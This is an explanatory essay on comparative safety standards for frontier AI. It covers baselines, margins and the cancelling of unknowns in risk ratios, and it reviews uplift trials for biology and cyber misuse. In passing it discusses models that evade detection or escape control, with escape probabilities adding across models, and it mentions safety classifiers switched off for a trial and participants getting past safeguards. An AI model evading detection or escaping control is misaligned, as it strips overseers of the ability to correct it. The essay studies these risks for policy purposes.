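# Comparative and incremental safety standards for AI models

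## What a comparative safety claim says and what it leaves open

Under a comparative safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI), the developer of a new model must show that the model adds little to existing risk, or that it is no less safe than an earlier model. The alternative, absolute demonstration, is to show that a model's risk is below an acceptable level without reference to any other model. Comparative standards are already established in other industries. US regulators clear some medical devices because they resemble devices already on sale, and the GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes AI companies' more recent adoption of the idea.

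The standards mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or surpass the most capable ones in use. Developers train such a model on a vast body of data and find out afterwards what it can do, largely through capability evaluations, which test whether it can carry out a dangerous task such as breaking into a simulated company network. Risk depends not only on the model's capabilities but also on its safeguards, which include training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring its use and protecting the model itself against theft.

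On August 18, 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that the model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it did. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, which calls for stronger safeguards.

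A developer in this position could defend the release by arguing that the model is safe, meaning that with its safeguards in place, the expected harm is low enough to accept. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 takes this approach by barring the release of a model with High capability (one level below Critical) until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The developer could instead argue that the model is no riskier than the last one. Since the new model is more dangerous in the wrong hands, that argument would have to rely on its safeguards being stronger than the old model's. Evidence that is good enough to support this comparison may be nearly useless for showing that the model is safe.

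### The two claims written out

In symbols, the absolute claim is

R(new) ≤ L

and the comparative safety claim is

R(new) ≤ R(baseline) + margin

R(new) is the risk of the new model with its safeguards in place, measured as expected harm over some period, such as dollars of damage per year. The limit, L, is the highest acceptable risk. R(baseline) is the same quantity as R(new) for whatever the developer compares the new model with: a world without AI, the tools of a given date, human performance, or another specific AI model, called a reference model. The margin is the largest acceptable increase over the baseline risk. If the margin is zero, the claim is that the new model is no riskier than the baseline. The new model's marginal risk is the risk it adds, R(new) − R(baseline).

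*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "absolute" and "marginal" safety claims. Its example of an absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents inside approved company environments. Its example of a marginal claim is that a system is at least as safe as its previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks. The paper recommends marginal claims where nobody can quantify absolute safety but some inference about relative safety is possible.

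In some industries L is a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI has no such figure. Companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that their documents use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) records that Anthropic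 put off setting a threshold for cyberattacks, then dropped the category from the February 2026 version of its policy with the question still open. Much of the appeal of a comparative claim is that the developer doesn't need to set L.

### How an unknown factor cancels

The rest of the appeal is arithmetical. Murray and colleagues build up the risk of an attack from four factors: how many people or groups attempt it, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Anterola and colleagues merge the two counts into one and write

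expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. Capability evaluations bear on P. They tell a developer next to nothing about N, which depends on how many people want to do harm and think a model would help them.

Suppose that 2 percent of attempts at some cyberattack succeed with the old model and 2.2 percent with the new one, and that each successful attack costs $1 million. The number of attempts could be anything from 10 to 10,000.

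| Attempts per year (N) | Old model's risk | New model's risk | Added risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.2 million | $0.22 million | $0.02 million | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $22 million | $2 million | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | $200 million | $220 million | $20 million | 1.1 |

If L is $10 million a year, the new model passes easily at 10 attempts and fails badly at 10,000. The verdict flips at about 455 attempts, and a developer who cannot tell which side of 455 the truth lies on cannot make the absolute claim. The ratio of the two risks, however, is

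(N × 0.022 × h) / (N × 0.02 × h) = 1.1

whatever N may be, and h drops out along with it. Knowing neither number, the developer can still state that the new model is 10 percent riskier than the old one. If the permitted margin is 20 percent, it passes.

N cancels in the ratio, but the comparative formula contains a sum, so whether N matters depends on how the margin is stated. N still cancels if the margin is 20 percent of the baseline's risk, but not if it is $1 million a year. The added risk is $20,000 in the top row of the table and $20 million in the bottom row, so we would need to know N to tell whether the new model passes. A margin of zero avoids the problem, because N affects the size of the difference but not its sign.

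Some measurement error cancels in the same way. Anterola and colleagues draw their evidence of cyber capability from a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and they caution that success there is not a direct estimate of success in real crime. But if real attacks succeed half as often as simulated ones for both models, that factor of one half cancels out of the ratio. More generally, Williams and colleagues note in a footnote that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and have left little data, but that a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

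### What the comparison takes for granted

In the bottom row of the table, the old model already accounts for $200 million of damage a year, twenty times the limit. The new model is worse, but it still meets the comparative standard of being "no more than 20 percent riskier". To conclude that the new model is safe, one must also show that R(baseline) + margin ≤ L. That requires an absolute safety demonstration for the baseline, so this harder kind of demonstration has to be done at least once.

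Lee and colleagues list a form of argument in which system X is judged safe because it is similar to system Y, which is taken to be safe. The conclusion depends on Y being safe, a premise that is easy to overlook. In one of their scenarios, a new language model counts as safe because it does as well on safety benchmarks as ChatGPT and Gemini, but the wide use of those models is not evidence that they are low risk. A clean record is also limited evidence when the harm is rare. A model that caused catastrophes at random, at an average rate of three a year, would still get through about one year in twenty without any.

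Sometimes nobody has examined the baseline. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two human reviewers who score tenders. There is no correct score for a tender, only earlier human judgements, which vary between reviewers. The claim therefore had to be that a human working with the AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two humans. This claim is sensible, and probably the only one available, but it shows that the new procedure is good enough only if the old one was. That may be tolerable for tenders. For frontier models, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing each model with earlier AI systems, instead of with humans or tools without AI, can gradually normalise intolerable risks.

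The number of attempts, N, also cancels only if it is the same for both models. Suppose the new model is cheaper or better known, and attempts double from 1,000 to 2,000. Risk then rises from $20 million to $44 million, a ratio of 2.2, while the ratio measured in evaluations is still 1.1. If k is the number of attempts with the new model divided by the number with the old, the true ratio is k × 1.1, and the new model stays within a 20 percent margin only if k is below about 1.09. The comparison therefore replaces one unknown, N, with another, k. This helps when a new version replaces an old one for the same users on the same terms, since k should then be close to 1, but it helps much less when the new model reaches people whom the old one did not.

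Some evidence suggests that AI changes the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios and estimated that current AI raised the risk in seven of them. All four factors, including the number of attackers and the number of attempts, contributed across the scenarios. The estimates are tentative, and they compare AI with little or no AI, not one model with the next. But if AI draws in attackers at all, there is no obvious reason for successive models to draw in the same number.

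Risk also depends on how a model is released. Anterola and colleagues multiply AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for public access through a developer's own interface and lower for restricted access. The factor can exceed 1 for open weights, because anyone can download, copy and retrain the model and remove its protections. These values are illustrative assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that a downloadable model is riskier than a model with identical test results that cannot be downloaded. Accidents raise a similar difficulty, because harms such as bad health advice probably grow with the number of users, as Williams and colleagues point out.

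### Why developers cannot simply prove safety

Regulators and companies do not insist on the absolute claim, mainly because nobody yet knows how to establish it rigorously for a frontier model. The natural way to do so would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aerospace and other safety-critical industries use it too.

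OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company said the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

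A classical safety case starts from a specification. Engineers list the hazards, show that each component behaves as designed, and rely on the same inputs producing the same outputs. Lee and colleagues observe that frontier models violate nearly all of these assumptions, because their behaviour is not fully specified and can change with the wording of a request or with further training. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI have instead relied mostly, so far, on the failure to find problems around the time of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test aircraft have not crashed. Ziosi and colleagues add that no safety case can rule out unknown risks, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

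The estimates of harm are also poor. Anterola and colleagues anchor their cyber model to an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The range is this wide even though cybercrime is a familiar harm with many victims to survey. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin to support any quantitative threshold.

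Comparing a new model with an old one works well when the risk estimates for both share the same tenfold uncertainty. It doesn't help with a hazard that nobody thought to test for, unless the old model happens to have that hazard to the same degree.

### The parts of a comparative standard

Under Lee and colleagues' template for marginal claims, a developer specifies a comparator, a set of metrics, a margin and a level of statistical confidence. The developer then shows that Δ ≤ δ with confidence of at least α, where Δ is the measured difference in risk and δ is the margin. The template covers the first four of the six parts that a comparative standard for AI models needs: (1) a baseline, (2) a measure of risk, (3) a margin, (4) a test, (5) a rule for new capabilities and (6) a safeguard against accumulating risk.

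The choice of baseline determines R(baseline), and if the baseline is risky enough, almost any model will pass. The measure gives the developer an observable form of R. It is usually a proxy, such as the success rate on a capability evaluation, which covers P but leaves N and h to be assumed. The margin needs a unit as well as a number, because what the developer must know depends on whether the margin is a percentage or a dollar figure. The test is needed because evaluations are samples. A developer who runs only a few trials will find no clear difference between almost any two models, and the standard must not count that as proof that they are equally safe.

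A rule for new capabilities covers the case where the baseline is zero. If no attempt succeeds with the old model and 2 percent succeed with the new one, the ratio is undefined, and a 20 percent margin over zero allows no increase. Astra came close to this situation as the first OpenAI model at the Critical level. The guard against accumulation is necessary because developers release models in series, and each one that passes can serve as the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that, with investment growing and more models appearing every year, using existing models as the baseline could easily make the total risk from AI grow exponentially, even if every developer kept within the margin.

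## Choosing what to compare a new model with

Suppose a novice who sets out to make a known biological weapon has a 1 percent chance of success without AI, a 9 percent chance with the AI models already public, and a 10 percent chance with a new model that its developer wants to release. These invented figures show how much the new model's added risk depends on the baseline. Compared with having no AI, using the new model adds nine percentage points and makes success ten times as likely. Compared with using the public models, it adds one point and makes success about 11 percent more likely.

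The choice of baseline can decide whether a new model passes. If the margin is 20 percent of the baseline, the same model fails badly against a baseline of 1 percent, where the limit is 1.2 percent, but passes against a baseline of 9 percent, where the limit is 10.8 percent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms instead, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The advice is sound, but with absolute increases the number of attempts no longer cancels out.

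Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline, such as the 1 percent, leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline, such as the 9 percent, includes the most dangerous models that people can already get. Developers also compare new models with human performance and with their own previous model, and these baselines fit neither label neatly.

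### A world without AI

A comparison with no AI measures AI's total contribution to a risk. Developers need this measurement to decide whether a capability needs special safeguards at all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, places a model in the lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or only minor help to experts.

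Estimating the novice's 1 percent requires watching novices attempt the task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the internet but without AI. Current evaluations rely on static benchmarks, but Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should concentrate on measuring what a model adds to a person's abilities.

An AI-free control group is getting hard to assemble. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and a biology student may have learned much of the subject from a chatbot. Any such help raises the measured baseline, which makes the new model look safer than it is. If it lifts the control group from 1 percent to 3, for example, the measured uplift falls from nine points to seven.

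Some hazards, such as AI systems escaping human control, can't exist in a world without AI. Their baseline risk is therefore zero, unlike that of cyberattacks, which happen without AI but which AI can make worse. When the baseline is zero, the marginal risk equals the total risk, so the comparison doesn't help and the developer has to show that the model's risk is acceptable in absolute terms.

### The tools of a fixed date

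A developer can make the vague baseline "without AI" more definite by naming a year. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, 2026, does this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to take such a weapon from design to deployment, where the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and "a small number" might mean hundreds. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

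Without the footnote fixing the comparison date, the threshold would stop applying to new models once any public model could replace the specialist. Teams would no longer have to recruit one, so no later model could make the difference that the definition requires. With the date fixed, every model that can replace the specialist crosses the threshold, even if many others can too.

Anthropic's "pre-AI" baseline still includes some capable AI, because the best models of 2023 include GPT-4. OpenAI uses an earlier baseline for biological and chemical risk. Its second tier covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's April 2025 rules, quotes the same 2021 baseline and a separate one for AI research, where OpenAI compares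 the model's effect with what its own researchers could do in 2024. If Anthropic and OpenAI tested the same model on the same task, they could report different amounts of uplift just because their baseline years differ. OpenAI's baseline years may also change, since the company is rewriting those rules, according to an August report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

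Comparing a new model with what people could do at a fixed date, such as 2021, gets harder as time passes. Developers retire old models, web pages change, and volunteers cannot unlearn what they have learned since. Developers soon have to estimate what people could have done then instead of observing it.

The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper, a novice in 2026 will do better than one in 2021 even without a model, so directly comparing the two would overstate AI's effect. Better screening of orders for dangerous materials would have the opposite effect. A cleaner comparison removes only the AI that appeared after the chosen date and leaves the rest of the world as it is now.

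### Human performance

When a system takes over a job from people, the obvious standard is that it should do the job as safely as they did. This standard is most developed in automated driving. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

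A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. An automated vehicle could therefore beat the national crash statistics and still fall short of the legal standard. Crash records do not show which drivers were careful, so regulators have had to define one. The guidance in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The system should avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided. This gives engineers a definite test, but only for the few kinds of emergency that the model covers.

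Comparisons of actual crashes use ordinary human drivers as the baseline. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo published one in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. Compared with human benchmarks for the same cities, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse. Modest errors in the benchmark would not erase gaps this large.

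The benchmark was hard to build. Driving a mile on a motorway is much safer than driving one in a city centre, so the researchers had to find human crash rates for similar streets and adjust them for where in each city the robotaxis drove. Differences in weather, time of day and the age of the cars are harder to adjust for. Reporting also differs, because US regulators require operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes, while human drivers leave many minor ones unreported. The study could show little about deaths, because American drivers are involved in a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, and at that rate the study's 56.7 million miles would produce fewer than one.

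In a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding instead matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar circumstances. They found that automated vehicles were safer in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely to crash during turns. However, matching crashes doesn't show how many miles the vehicles drove in each condition, so a fleet that does an unusually large share of its driving at dusk could produce the same result as one that drives badly at dusk.

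Frontier models have no obvious counterpart to miles driven, and developers mostly use the human baseline to describe what a model can do. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control covers models that have broadly the same effect as an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. Models in the third tier outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects. But a model as skilled as a human expert does not necessarily pose the same risk, because a company can run thousands of copies of it at once, all with the same flaws. The comparison is even weaker for misuse, because millions of people can open a chatbot but few would-be attackers can hire a willing virologist.

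In the tender-scoring pilot, nobody could say how good the human reviewers had been. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) notes that this gap is especially common in long-standing processes that are considered safe by convention.

### The developer's previous model

For a routine update, the easiest comparison is with the previous version. The developer has both models and can run the same tests on each to see whether the update made anything worse.

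The best reference model can depend on the risk being assessed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison, because OpenAI never made a GPT-5.3 Thinking. That choice makes sense for assessing how the new model responds to ordinary harmful requests. For cyber risk, the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex is arguably a closer match. GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, and those safeguards build on the ones for GPT-5.3 Codex.

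The old model's test results also go out of date. After a release, people find better ways to draw abilities out of a model, such as giving it new tools, so OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound. Suppose the old model succeeded in 4 percent of attempts when its developer first tested it and succeeds in 6 percent with today's tools, while the new model succeeds in 6.5 percent with those tools. Comparing the new model's result with the old model's original 4 percent gives an increase of 2.5 points, but 2 of those points come from the tools.

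Retesting the old model gives the correct increase of half a point, but it also raises the baseline from 4 percent to 6. No one decided that those two additional points were acceptable. A developer who looks only at the difference between versions will miss this two-point rise because it happened between releases.

### The most dangerous model already available

A developer can also ask what its release would change, given what people can already get. To answer, it needs to know about other companies' models and safeguards, which outsiders rarely see in full, and to make assumptions about how attackers choose their tools.

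Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a new model would add no misuse risk because an equally capable, dangerous model is already available. Attackers must know about the existing model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using both. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable. A novice may lack the computing equipment to run an open model, for example. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because attackers could probably do more in some cases with both models than with either one alone.

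Awareness alone can greatly change how much a new model adds. The 9 percent success rate in the running example assumes that every novice uses the public models. If only half of them realise these models can help, and the other half still succeed 1 percent of the time, the average is 5 percent. If the new model is so famous that everyone tries it, its release then raises the success rate to 10 percent, an increase of five percentage points instead of one.

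The reasoning fails more completely for accidents, because one accident does not replace another. The essay *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each month, or about 11 percent over a year. If an equally careless laboratory is already operating, opening this one raises the yearly risk from 11 percent to about 21 percent, adding nearly as much risk as the first did. Williams and colleagues make the same point about models that might escape control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping, having two could double the probability of an escape.

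Some developers might also count models that their competitors have not released yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that every company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In the example, a developer who expects a rival to reach 10 percent next month could put its own contribution at zero, and the rival could do the same. Both companies could conclude that releasing their models would do no harm, even if neither model exists yet.

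### Which figure belongs in a release decision

The one-point figure is right for a developer that is deciding whether to release a single model and cannot affect the 9 percent. For example, the public models might have open weights, which nobody can recall once downloaded, and the novices might already know how to use them. Holding back the new model would then prevent one success in every hundred attempts, and it would be false to claim that it would prevent nine.

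The nine-point figure is the right one to use when somebody can still change the 9 percent. A regulator with authority over all the models can do so, as can a developer whose own earlier model accounts for most of the danger, since the company could withdraw that model or strengthen its safeguards. The nine-point figure also matters if the public models are likely to disappear or become safer. If their developers fix them next month, the novice's chance without the new model falls back towards 1 percent, and the new model becomes responsible for nearly all of the increase.

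Adding up the effects of removing one model at a time does not give the total risk from the models either. If we treat the public models as a single old model and assume that novices use whichever model works best, removing the new model lowers their success rate from 10 percent to 9. Removing only the old one changes nothing, because they use the new one anyway. Removing both lowers the rate to 1 percent. The two models together therefore add nine points of risk, but their separate contributions sum to one, which leaves eight points attributed to neither model. Each developer can truthfully report that its model makes almost no difference.

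Alaga and Chen warn that with a shift towards post-AI baselines, each new model can seem to add an acceptable amount of risk while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. The wording of five companies' documents shows the same inconsistency.

| Company and date of document | Baseline |
|---|---|
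| Anthropic, July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023 (novel chemical and biological weapons) |
| OpenAI, undated | The tools of 2021 (known chemical and biological threats) |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information available now, including open-weights models |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

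Amazon's wording is the hardest to classify because "existing tools" could mean only search engines or also include every chatbot on the market. If it includes chatbots, the baseline rises with each public release, even if Amazon's wording stays the same.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include all five companies in the table, makes the case against a fixed baseline in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It says that static standards are clear and consistent but could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also says that without shared rules for the industry, a company may be unable to maintain such standards. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, an expense that a rival without such monitoring would avoid. If attackers moved to the rival's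 model, OpenAI would have spent the money for little gain in safety.

But the Forum concedes the main objection to a moving baseline. Increases in risk that are each too small to cross any threshold can compound into what the Forum calls "risk creep", and one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone. The handicap argument also depends on attackers switching to the rival's model, so it is weaker when the conditions Williams and colleagues list don't hold.

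The Forum's argument that a company should not bear the cost of a strict standard alone doesn't justify leaving the larger figure out of a safety report, since publishing a second number costs almost nothing. Alaga and Chen ask for something close to this disclosure. They recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Anthropic already promises part of this by committing to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's marginal contribution is small.

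A developer could reasonably use the fixed baseline to decide which safeguards a capability needs, and the current baseline to estimate what a particular release would change. In the example, the developer would report both the nine-point increase and the one-point increase. A government that saw only the one-point increase could not tell that AI had already made the novice nine times as likely to succeed.

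## Measuring the risk a model adds

Nobody has measured success rates like the novice's 1, 9 and 10 percent, because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon. Instead, they measure a substitute for P, the probability that an attempt succeeds. They give people a harmless task of similar difficulty and compare those who have the model with those who don't, or they give the models test questions and compare the scores. Neither result means much unless somebody has specified who is making the attempt, what they are attempting and what obstacles they face.

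### A framework for openly released models

The usual way of specifying these things comes from a dispute about open-weight models. Critics warned that such models could explain how to make biological weapons, and defenders replied that the same information was already on the web. A policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, urged people to think about marginal risk relative to closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then turned the idea into six steps, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. One of their two worked cases concerns sexualised images of real people made without their consent:

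1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the culprits are mostly individuals altering pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals between them.
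4. Present evidence of added risk. Users can train an open image model further to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the result, others need little skill to use it. Real incidents had already occurred.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the new risk. The models run on a laptop or even a phone, so nobody can stop them spreading, but platforms can act against models tailored to this use and against the images.
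6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, the images may move to small or encrypted platforms that nobody moderates.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They judged the added risk low in their other case, automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Astra's skill at hacking puts that assumption in doubt, although Astra is not an open-weight model.

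Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that these studies were not necessarily flawed, only insufficient on their own to show added risk. If nobody has established the existing risk or the state of the defences, neither a critic nor the developer can show whether an open model adds danger. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, which the framework doesn't assign. The researchers acknowledge that the framework also offers no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, and that it covers only hazards somebody has already thought of.

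Developers of open models have since adopted the approach. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, the company's first open-weight model, "Limited" for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risk, which the company defines as not materially expanding the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) bases the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get lighter checks.

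Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open models, also criticise current evaluations, most of which they say still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. They add that a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying the model afterwards. More than two years after the original framework, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

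### How an uplift trial works

The most direct evidence for the fourth step comes from an uplift trial, which resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly split participants into two groups, give one group the model and the other only the baseline tools, and set everyone the same task. Assessors who don't know who had the model then score the results. They may record whether each person finished, how far they got or how long they took, or rate a written plan.

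The participants are usually novices, since a common worry is that a model could stand in for years of training. Such a trial can't show how much the model would help an expert. The control group normally gets the internet without AI, but keeping AI out takes effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these evaluations, warns that control participants may see AI-written search results, use a chatbot after hours, or pick up tips from the other group. It also notes that incentives can dramatically affect performance. A volunteer with little at stake may give up when a determined attacker would continue.

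Let p₁ be the share of the model group that succeeds and p₀ the share of the control group. Researchers can report the uplift as a difference, p₁ − p₀, as a ratio, p₁ / p₀, or as an odds ratio:

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

For the novice whose chance of success rises from 1 percent to 10, the odds ratio is 11, close to the probability ratio of 10. The two ratios are close only when success is rare. An odds ratio of 4 could mean a rise from 1 percent to almost 4, or from 50 percent to 80, where the probability ratio is only 1.6. To estimate added harm, we need the difference between the probabilities, because that is the change in P.

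A trial can give the comparison group an older model instead of no AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and only the model varied. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was unrelated to weapons, but the same design could estimate the one-point increase from the old models to the new one, which a trial comparing the new model with internet access alone can't isolate.

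### What the biology trials found

Early trials found little added risk. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild and statistically non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and that a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. Both studies used models from 2023 and assessed only what people wrote, not laboratory work.

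The research group Active Site studied the question in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received training only in laboratory safety, and staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before assessing them.

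Four people with access to the models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from the models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to multiplying them by more than two and a half. So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect even a doubling.

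The model group did better on the intermediate results. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the control group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains like this could compound. If a model raised the chance of success by 20 percent at each of five independent stages, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by about 2.5. Such compounding would show up in completion of the core sequence, but too few participants completed that sequence to measure it.

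One explanation for the weak effect is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice contributed to the weak effect, the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

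*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends this kind of close reading for uplift studies in general. The paper reports a pilot of a protocol on volunteers and concludes that such studies should describe how AI changes people's work instead of running formal hypothesis tests. Description was informative about the Active Site trial because it helps to predict whether the finding will last. But a comparative standard still needs a number to compare with its margin, and description alone doesn't supply one.

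Models from the same period helped far more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, were split between the two conditions and typically did one long task each. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and the odds ratio was 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the percentages imply a ratio of about 3.5.

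The effect also depended on what the control group had. In one virology exercise, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the groups scored about the same, 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Unlike Active Site, Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards in place, so the uplift they measured is closer to that of the products people could use. Almost 90 percent of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

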